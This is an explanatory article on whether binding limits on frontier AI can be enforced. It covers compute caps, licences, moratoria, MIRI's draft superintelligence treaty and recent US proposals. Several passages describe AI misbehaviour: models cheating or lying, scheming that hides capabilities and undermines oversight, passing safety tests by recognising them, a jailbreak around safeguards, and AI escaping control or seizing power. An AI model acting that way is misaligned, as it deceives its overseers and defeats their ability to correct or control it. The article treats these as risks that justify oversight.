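# Binding limits on AI development and deployment, and whether they can be enforced

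## What a binding limit on AI is, and what makes it enforceable

A binding limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that forbids, caps or requires permission for some activity in building or using AI, with a penalty for anyone who breaks it. Supporters want governments to apply such limits to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many want the rules to cover both development (the research and training that produce a model) and deployment (using or releasing it). Opponents prefer lighter oversight through disclosure, testing, standards, incident reports and liability for harm, without advance bans or a need for permission. Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, but much is also about whether anyone could make a limit effective, since a ban that companies can ignore, or that a rival country never adopts, may be expensive and add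 little safety.

"Strong restraint" is a descriptive label for the view that binding rules should hold back the development and deployment of the most powerful AI until stated conditions are met. It is not the name of an established doctrine, and writers on the subject use different terms. The computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in 2000 of "relinquishment". The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), defined restraint as a decision to withhold indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it, which is stricter than most current proposals for AI. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but is writing for himself, prefers "capability restraint" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. His term also includes voluntary slowing, as when a company that is ahead of its rivals uses its lead to do safety work. Voluntary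 slowing is not a binding limit, because the company can reverse it at any time without penalty.

### How a frontier model is made, and where a rule can apply

Developers train frontier models in data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which a few firms design and manufacture. Carlsmith considers this dependence on a very specific supply chain a significant source of leverage for anyone who wants to slow AI down. For example, a government can restrict who buys the chips, or require the owner of a large data centre to register it and report what runs there.

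In the next stage, training, the developer feeds the model a vast quantity of text and other data in small pieces called tokens. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) so that the model predicts each next token a little better. Engineers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model of two trillion parameters on fifty trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a later phase, reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks and rewards success. This works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A rule on training can cap the total computation, or it can require approval for runs above a set amount, called a compute threshold.

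Developers research new methods in smaller experiments alongside training, and a better method gets the same ability from less computation. A law could forbid particular lines of research, such as work on AI that improves itself, but the experiments can be small and look much like other computing, so research is probably the hardest stage to police.

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it internally and uses it to write code and run experiments for its successor. A rule that starts at release doesn't cover this internal use. Most leading companies release a model by selling access to it while keeping the weights on their own servers, so they can later withdraw it or cut off a customer. Others publish the weights, after which nobody can recall the copies. For particular uses, such as prescribing medicines or choosing military targets, a regulator can act on the user instead of the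 model. *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a survey of the field, counts all of these stages, from research to use, as things that governance can shape.

### From disclosure to a permanent ban

Proposals for governing frontier AI run roughly from weak to strong:

| Kind of rule | What a developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or report facts about a model, its risks and any accidents |
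| Testing duty | Test the model for stated dangers and report the results |
| Red line | Never build or use AI for one specific purpose or behaviour, whatever the benefit |
| Licence | Wait for an authority's approval before training or releasing a model |
| Compute cap | Keep every training run below a fixed number of FLOP |
| Moratorium | Stop until a set date, or until a condition is met |
| Permanent ban | Stop, with no provision for starting again |

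Disclosure and testing duties are a lighter form of oversight than binding limits. A government may fine a company for neglecting them, but a company that complies can still build what it likes. Disclosure also leaves the company much freedom in its wording. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version of the same report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Both statements were accurate, but the public one would have given readers a different impression from METR's figure.

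The remaining rules in the table are binding limits, and their order is only approximate. A red line against letting AI launch nuclear weapons would barely restrict developers, whereas a red line against AI that improves AI could stop much of their research. Licences vary just as widely, depending on the standard for approval. Carlsmith favours a demanding standard. He would make it illegal for a company to proceed with AI that might kill everyone unless a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards, and he compares this with what governments already require of nuclear power and commercial flight. If the authority approved every application, the same licence would be little more than a duty to test. A moratorium becomes a permanent ban if nobody can ever meet the condition for ending it.

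### Four tests of enforceability

Enforceability is how far a rule can work in practice. It depends on whether the rule is clear, someone can detect a breach, an authority is able and willing to act, and the penalty outweighs the gain from breaking the rule. A serious failure in any one of these can make the other three ineffective.

Suppose a country requires companies to get a licence from a national regulator before training any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. (Outsiders have guessed that a leading model of early 2026 took about that much.) The rule is fairly clear, because a number is easier to apply than a phrase like "dangerously powerful AI" and a company can estimate its total before it starts. Its drafters would still have to decide whether the count includes reinforcement learning, failed runs, and the computation an older model used to produce training data for the new one. Otherwise,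 a company could spread its work across those categories, pass 10²⁷ and deny it. The number is also only a proxy for danger, and as methods improve, runs below the limit will produce models that used to require runs above it.

The scale of a large training run makes it easier to detect. A modern AI chip performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second and might sustain 40% of that over a long run. At this rate, 10²⁷ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chips working for a hundred days, though faster chips would reduce that number in proportion. Such a cluster draws hundreds of megawatts, and its owner can't easily hide the building or the power lines. But from outside, one forbidden run looks much like several permitted ones, or like a company running models for its customers. The regulator would therefore need verification, a way to check that the parties to a rule are keeping it,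 which probably means inspectors, records of computation, or both.

An authority must then be able to act, and to demand evidence that a company would rather withhold. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests what difference legal power might make. Its staff spent 11 weeks there in 2026 with the company's consent, and Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from what they published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. A regulator with a warrant would not have to accept such terms. It could also close a data centre, at least in its own country. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, and much less so about international regulation, where there is no equivalent of a national government.

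A company that cares only about money will keep the rule when *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* the size of the penalty and *G* the gain from the breach. With a one-in-four chance of punishment, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain. The gain may be very large. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put revenue growth at three to four times a year for OpenAI and ten times for Anthropic. If tenfold growth depended entirely on new models, a company that froze for six months would end up with less than a third of the revenue it would otherwise have reached, because tenfold annual growth is about 3.2-fold growth over six months. That exaggerates the loss, since existing models go on winning customers. Even so, a fixed fine that looks severe when a legislature passes it may look like an ordinary business expense two years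 later. Withdrawing the licence or ordering the data centre to be switched off remains a better deterrent because the resulting loss grows with the business.

### From the pause letter to the bills of 2026

The public argument over such limits took shape in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It has more than 31,000 signatures, including those of AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and business figures such as Elon Musk. The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared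 safety protocols, subject to independent audit. The letter also called for new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, and measures that belong to lighter oversight, such as auditing and liability for harm.

The proposed pause would have made a poor rule by all four tests. The letter gave no measure of "more powerful", though the institute later suggested training computation as a proxy. Fortune (2023) noted at the time that the letter did not explain how verification would work. It also did not name an authority or a penalty. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thought it far too mild and argued for an indefinite halt. The pause never happened. Companies spent vast sums on infrastructure for still larger models, and OpenAI announced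 GPT-5 in August 2025. The letter may have had more effect on governments, and some observers credited it with creating a new sense of urgency among them.

Later proposals were for longer halts to AI that was further off. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The prohibition would end once those conditions were met, so it is a moratorium. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in the United States and Britain had introduced bills to ban superintelligence by September 2026. According to Brinsa, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down that same month.

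### AI in December 2026, and the forecasts

AI can now do some intellectual work that no human had managed. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checkers the next day. For software, the usual measure is METR's "time horizon", which rates a task by how long a human expert needs for it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at 24-hour tasks. By early March a model had reached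 roughly 12 hours, up from five, although the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. AI does less well at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Forecasters have brought their dates forward mainly because AI seems to be speeding up AI research. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the evaluators include other companies' models. The result still surprised the AI Futures Project,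 a forecasting group. Even in its most aggressive model, an AI-driven speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company would rather have its research done by AI alone than by the best human team without AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of that happening before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and they call for an industry-wide pause.

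In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) disputes the extrapolations behind such dates. Using the companies' own data on real research work, Naam calculates that time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times what OpenAI sees internally, at an 80% success rate, and 41 times what Google sees. This is a strong objection to the view that AI will carry out year-long projects alone next year. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate for Anthropic, because models that fail at long, messy projects can still speed up the people who run them.

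A limit on AI that a government could enforce today may be unenforceable by the time it decides to act. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, identifies three likely causes: advanced chips spread to more owners, better algorithms reduce the computation that a dangerous model needs, or a developer releases a catastrophically dangerous model. Any of these could undermine the 10²⁷ FLOP licence. If enough owners have enough chips, inspectors no longer know where to look; better algorithms bring dangerous training runs under the threshold; and a licence to train has no effect on a model whose weights are already public.

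## The case for prohibiting superintelligence until it can be built safely

Supporters of a prohibition argue that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably do what its makers intend, and that if such a system escaped human control, people might never regain it. They add that nobody can tell before a training run whether it will produce a system capable of escaping, and that such a system would endanger everyone, wherever it was trained. If they are right on all these points, the limit has to come early, cover development as well as deployment, and bind every country.

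In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for prohibiting superintelligence until it can be built safely, and they include the full text of a proposed treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. They start from the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that building superintelligence with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction.

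### The argument

Alignment means giving an AI system goals and behaviour that match what people intend. Training sets a model's weights automatically, so engineers do not write its goals line by line. Researchers can link some patterns in the weights to particular inputs, but they cannot edit a model to give it a chosen goal or be certain why it made a particular choice. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still fail at much easier tasks. Users can word requests to get answers the developer meant to block, and models sometimes cheat at their tasks or lie to users. Better methods may be possible, but these failures suggest that nobody has them now, which is all a temporary prohibition needs to assume.

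Advanced AI could also destabilise economies, start wars, help terrorists make biological weapons or entrench dictators. The MIRI team thinks humanity would probably survive all of that, and is more worried about systems capable enough to take power from people permanently. Such a system might kill everyone deliberately, for example to stop humans from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. Lighter oversight depends heavily on learning from accidents through incident reports, court-awarded damages and product withdrawals, which would be impossible after an accident that killed everyone.

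The limit has to come early because capabilities are so hard to predict. Scher and colleagues would rather restrict what a model can do than how much computation goes into it, but nobody can say with confidence what a model will be able to do before training it. They therefore use computation as a proxy and set the limit low. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has another reason for acting before a dangerous model exists. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he warns that once a developer has paid for an expensive system there will be enormous pressure to use it, and a temptation to leak or steal it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people across all cognitive tasks.)

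A limit in one country would not delay superintelligence for long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Nobody can test this argument on a superintelligence, because none exists. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* when they applied safety-case methods to the book. A safety case is a structured chain of claims and evidence that engineers use to justify operating a dangerous system. The evidence can be measurements of the machine when the machine is familiar, but at the book's level of uncertainty it may have to be structural and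 theoretical argument. Any figure for the risk is therefore a matter of judgment, and AI researchers are the obvious people to ask.

### What experts estimate

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. The team asked about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction. The paper also reports the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which another team questioned AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

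| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same as the second row, within 100 years | 5% |
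| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The MIRI team's 10% is at the high end of these medians, although between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the question, gave at least that much. The MIRI report also quotes prominent individuals who go higher. Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said 10–25%, though he was speaking of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation, which could fall well short of extinction.

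These estimates are rough. Researchers asked about extinction through loss of control gave higher estimates than those asked about extinction through AI by any route, even though the first cannot be more likely than the second. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, raised the possibility that the survey was biased toward alarm. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replied in its *FAQ* that four different wordings had produced similar answers. This makes it unlikely that the result depends on one phrasing, but it doesn't show that the respondents were typical. Grace and colleagues offer some reassurance, having found that most groups took part at similar rates. They also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

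The survey is also three years old. Its respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, whereas the AI Futures Project now gives roughly the same chance of something similar before 2028. A researcher who thought there were 24 years left to solve alignment might well give a higher risk today.

### From a 10% risk to a prohibition

Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction plainly unacceptable. They note that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is a good argument for stringent precautions but a weaker one for prohibition, because nuclear regulators allow reactors that meet their standards.

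The decision depends on more than the size of the risk. Let *p* be the chance of extinction under some milder policy, such as licensing, and *q* the chance under a prohibition. If *V* is the harm of extinction and *C* is the extra losses from prohibition, then prohibition is the better choice when (*p* − *q*) × *V* > *C*. An expert who says 10% is estimating the risk on the course they expect the world to take, and that risk may be close to *p* or well above it. The surveys contain no estimate of *q*, which could be far from zero because a state might build superintelligence in secret, or the effort to stop a state from building it might lead to a major war.

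Even a small difference between *p* and *q* can matter. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives on average, and removing all of the superforecasters' 0.38% would save about 30 million. But a prohibition could also lose a similar number of lives by delaying the benefits of AI. Some 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could have prevented one death in twenty, a ten-year halt would lose 30 million lives. These assumptions are invented but not absurd. Under them, a perfectly effective prohibition would save about as many lives as it lost at the superforecasters' estimate, and at 10% it would be worthwhile even if it removed only a twentieth of the risk. The case is stronger at either figure if one also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent.

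The researchers who supplied the estimates did not, as a group, want to stop AI progress. Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. Only 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower", while 27% preferred the current speed and 39% something faster. More than half of those who answered another question thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. The survey therefore does not show expert support for a ban. But the question about pace concerned AI progress in general, and a researcher who did not expect human-level AI until the 2040s could consistently want both five more years of fast progress and a prohibition on superintelligence.

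Supporters of prohibition and supporters of licensing disagree mainly about whether any regulator could recognise a safe superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology. They reject licensing here because, they say, nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". If that is true, an honest regulator would refuse every application, and licensing would amount to a prohibition until the science improved. But a regulator under commercial or political pressure can give in one application at a time, whereas governments would have to act openly and together to lift a ban set by treaty.

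### The October 2025 statement and Aguirre's caps

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, introduced in the previous section, is much less detailed and has drawn far more support. It had 71,390 signatures by July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories were the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right. The group could be this broad partly because signatories didn't have to agree on a probability of extinction. The institute's introduction to the statement lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security as well as extinction.

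The statement's second condition, "strong public buy-in", is democratic, so proof of safety alone would not be enough. The public seems to support the prohibition for now. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling by the institute in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll found broadly similar results. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the statement has no threshold, authority or penalty that could turn their agreement into a rule.

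Aguirre proposes some of the missing parts. He separates what governments should prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from what they should manage, such as the powerful general-purpose models that already exist. Rules for managing AI can leave grey areas, but a prohibition that rival countries have to verify needs hard limits that are as unambiguous as possible. Computation is one of the few things about AI that inspectors can measure, so Aguirre would cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which a model runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. He would limit speed as well because a model that thinks thousands of times faster than people might be uncontrollable even if its training used relatively little computation.

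For AI near human level, Aguirre considers a cap on computation too blunt and relies on liability and licences instead. If a system were highly capable, general and autonomous, its developers would be liable for any harm it caused, even without proof of fault, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges. Developers could avoid the harshest liability by showing that their system lacked one of the three properties. Aguirre hopes that most companies would then choose not to build AGI until they could make it controllable.

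Aguirre set the training cap at 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 because no one had yet used that much computation to train a model. Leading models had probably reached that level by early 2026 without becoming superintelligent, which supports his description of computation as a very imperfect proxy. He expects that the caps may need to change.

### The draft agreement

The MIRI treaty sets its limit a thousand times lower. Each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and not to permit activities that materially advance toward it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would rarely have to apply this definition, because the treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

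An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues limit it to two members because those countries lead in AI and a small group can act quickly. The council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold for thirty days without the council's approval. Either country could block a short-notice inspection of its own sites, because such inspections need the whole council's consent, and it could apparently also block a finding that it had broken the rules. To compensate for this weakness, the draft has each country run its own verification effort with its intelligence services.

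These are the main numerical limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |
| Holding a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips | Only in a monitored facility |

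This goes well beyond a freeze at the frontier. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times the computation the treaty would allow. Companies could keep running GPT-4 and its successors, but new general-purpose models would have to be much smaller. For a training run in the middle band, the developer would submit its code, data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, on site, and check that it used only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

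The limit on chips supports the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster of the permitted size could therefore break the reporting rule quickly, but training in the prohibited range would be impractical. Very few individuals own that many chips, although a well-funded university laboratory might. Countries would have 120 days to register larger clusters and move them into monitored facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory, and operators would have to switch off any whose use it could not verify.

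Enforcement begins with a complaint, which the suspected country has 36 hours to acknowledge and five days to answer. The council can then demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. If there is credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence in breach of the limits, any party may take "protective actions", even against a country that never joined. Except in emergencies, that party must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, the draft permits cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. The attacking state must publish its aims and its conditions for stopping, and it may not use the operation to seize territory or change a government. The other parties agree not to treat a measured action as aggression.

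The case for force depends much more on the level of risk than the case for a halt does. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear exchange, and on that view a strike on a data centre is a reasonable last resort. A government that put the risk at 10% would have to weigh it against the risk of a war between nuclear powers, and might reasonably decide not to strike. Scher and colleagues spell out the threat because they think clarity deters, but it will not deter a rival who doubts that any government is certain enough of doom to carry it out.

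A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its chipmaking equipment and large chip clusters. It would still be subject to protective actions afterwards.

### Why the authors would restrict research

The treaty also forbids some kinds of research. Its drafters consider such bans normally a bad idea but see no alternative here, because better methods can replace computation. By one estimate they cite, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take less than 2 × 10²² in ten years, or about twelve days on the 16 chips that anybody may own without registering them. A cap on computation that has to last for decades would therefore fail unless research slowed down too.

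Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues worry most about such jumps because inspectors might get no warning.

The restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would sort this research into controlled research, which it would monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

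The authors think enforcement is feasible because frontier AI development depends on few people. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Governments could interview these people, keep track of their jobs and protect whistleblowers. This might work for research that needs a large company, but the authors concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a different kind of AI. Such a breakthrough could do the most damage to the treaty and would be among the hardest to detect.

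### Why not pause later?

A government might prefer to let AI advance and stop when the danger is clearer, since later models would provide better evidence and might do some of the alignment research themselves. The MIRI team replies that there may be no clear signal to stop. It also doubts that early AGI could solve alignment quickly, and argues that a system capable enough to solve the problem may be too dangerous to use without the solution.

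Stopping late would also require more intrusive rules. As long as no existing model is dangerous to run, inspectors need to watch only for new training. Once a developer has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, inspectors must also control how people use it on every set of chips able to run it. During the delay, chips also spread to more owners, and governments may build secret data centres. Scher and colleagues therefore accept the risk of stopping too soon. They would also prepare for a halt of decades, because they think leaders can shorten a long pause more safely than they can extend a short one that proves inadequate.

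Their reply is strongest on enforcement, because a late halt would be harder to police whatever one thinks of the danger. It is less decisive on alignment, where their doubts about AI-assisted research are plausible but untested at the level of AI capability that matters.

### Political will and new methods

The treaty's proponents acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. They judged in mid-2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) repeated this when they published the proposal as a conference paper in July 2026. They also concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

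MIRI's *Summary* (2026) answers that political will is often lacking "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could change it quickly. The institute does not expect governments to adopt the treaty in one step. They might begin by jointly promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then exchange information about large training runs and test ways of verifying limits, and only after that negotiate binding ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the same team, favours first building an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to restrict AI, and using it for an international halt later. Building it would be useful preparation even for governments that are undecided about a halt. A similar sequence took decades in nuclear arms control, but it would have to run much faster for AI, for the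 reasons MIRI gives against waiting.

The scheme also assumes that training powerful AI will continue to require large amounts of computation. Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that new methods could defeat it. They already saw signs of this in models that become more capable by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a cap on training does not limit. At the time, they judged that running existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgment is harder to defend after METR's November estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work. If the estimate is even approximately right, a treaty that let companies keep running the models of 2026 would also have to control their use in AI research, and Scher and colleagues have said they do not know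 how difficult it would be to monitor that use.

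## The case for licences, red lines and a slower pace

A government that thought MIRI's treaty too burdensome or too unlikely to happen could still bind AI developers in narrower ways. It could require them to get approval before releasing a model, forbid a short list of uses and behaviours, or limit how fast they make their models more capable. People who favour such rules mostly think that frontier AI is dangerous enough to need binding limits, but that companies can build it safely if someone makes them take the time. Dario Amodei has proposed versions of all three during 2026. He runs Anthropic, which would gain or lose a great deal depending on the details of such rules.

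### Approval before release

Anthropic used to ask mainly for disclosure. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The company therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping that the evidence they produced would help legislators write better rules later. By June he thought it was time for those rules, because an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview had convinced him that frontier AI could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security.

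He compares AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He models his proposed regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. A company that trained a model above some compute threshold would have to submit it to a qualified outside tester, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tester would check for four risks: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and an ability to automate research that would make the other three worse. The government would then decide whether the risks were acceptable. If not, it could block the release or, unless the weights were already public, reverse it. It could act only on those four grounds, and there would be protections against political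 favouritism. The company would also have to guard its weights against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

Congress already had a related bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to have their systems tested but, unlike the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would not ban building them. It covers systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, about what 29,000 modern chips can do in a hundred days. Outsiders estimate that a leading model of early 2026 took about ten times as many. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the system. The department would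 test the system, partly in secret, and would use "red teams", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. It would then give the developer a formal report on the risks and possible safety measures. Anyone who released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

The bill would require more information than Amodei proposes, but it would give weaker control over release. Its ban on release applies only to developers who don't cooperate, so it wouldn't stop a cooperating developer from releasing a model that did badly in the tests. This makes it a testing duty with a heavy penalty, not quite a licence. It might lead to a licence, since the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including standards and licensing. The department would also have to consider options as drastic as nationalisation. The programme would end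 after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The fine may also be too small. A company cannot release a model to the public secretly, so the chance of punishment is high, but the minimum fine of $1 million a day is only $365 million a year. That is little more than 1% of the $30 billion or more that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise from private investors in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A court could impose a larger fine, and few companies would want to defy the government openly for a year, but the minimum fine alone would not stop a company that expected to make billions from a new model.

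Speed is a problem for any approval system. Amodei complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulator, and he wants both to move faster so that they can cope with drugs that AI discovers. If a regulator took even a year to review an AI model, the effect would be close to a moratorium, because the developer would probably have a better model waiting by then. A two-week review would leave time only for tests the regulator already had. Who the regulator should be is also unclear. The senators chose the Department of Energy, Amodei is open to private testers, and in Britain Parliament's human rights committee has called for a regulator.

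A few days after the June essay, the American government used a power of this kind against Anthropic. Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the government took the company's best models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's models too. The dispute was over a reported jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, which outside experts said applied to every frontier model. So a government can stop the sale of a model quickly when it wants to. But if the experts were right, officials had no technical reason to single out Anthropic first, and a published standard should prevent that kind of arbitrary decision.

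### Can a licence work without a reliable test?

The prohibitionists' objection that no regulator could recognise a safe system is stronger for some of Amodei's four risks than for others. Testers can find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack by asking it to carry one out on a practice network. They may underestimate its ability, but they can measure it. Loss of control is harder to test for because it depends on what a model would do with a real opportunity, and a capable model might behave well in a test because it recognises the test. The incidents S.2938 covers include "scheming behavior", in which an AI deceives people by hiding its capabilities or undermining their oversight, and a model that was good at this would pass the test.

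One reply is that the law can put the burden of proof on the developer, as it does on an aircraft manufacturer, so that a company with no convincing test gets no licence. Amodei's June proposal is less clear. He says that a model should have to meet high standards, but he describes a power to block a model once the government has determined that its risks are unacceptable. If the tests were inconclusive, a government with that power might well let the model through. Both schemes could be called licensing, but how strict a licence is depends largely on what happens when the tests are inconclusive.

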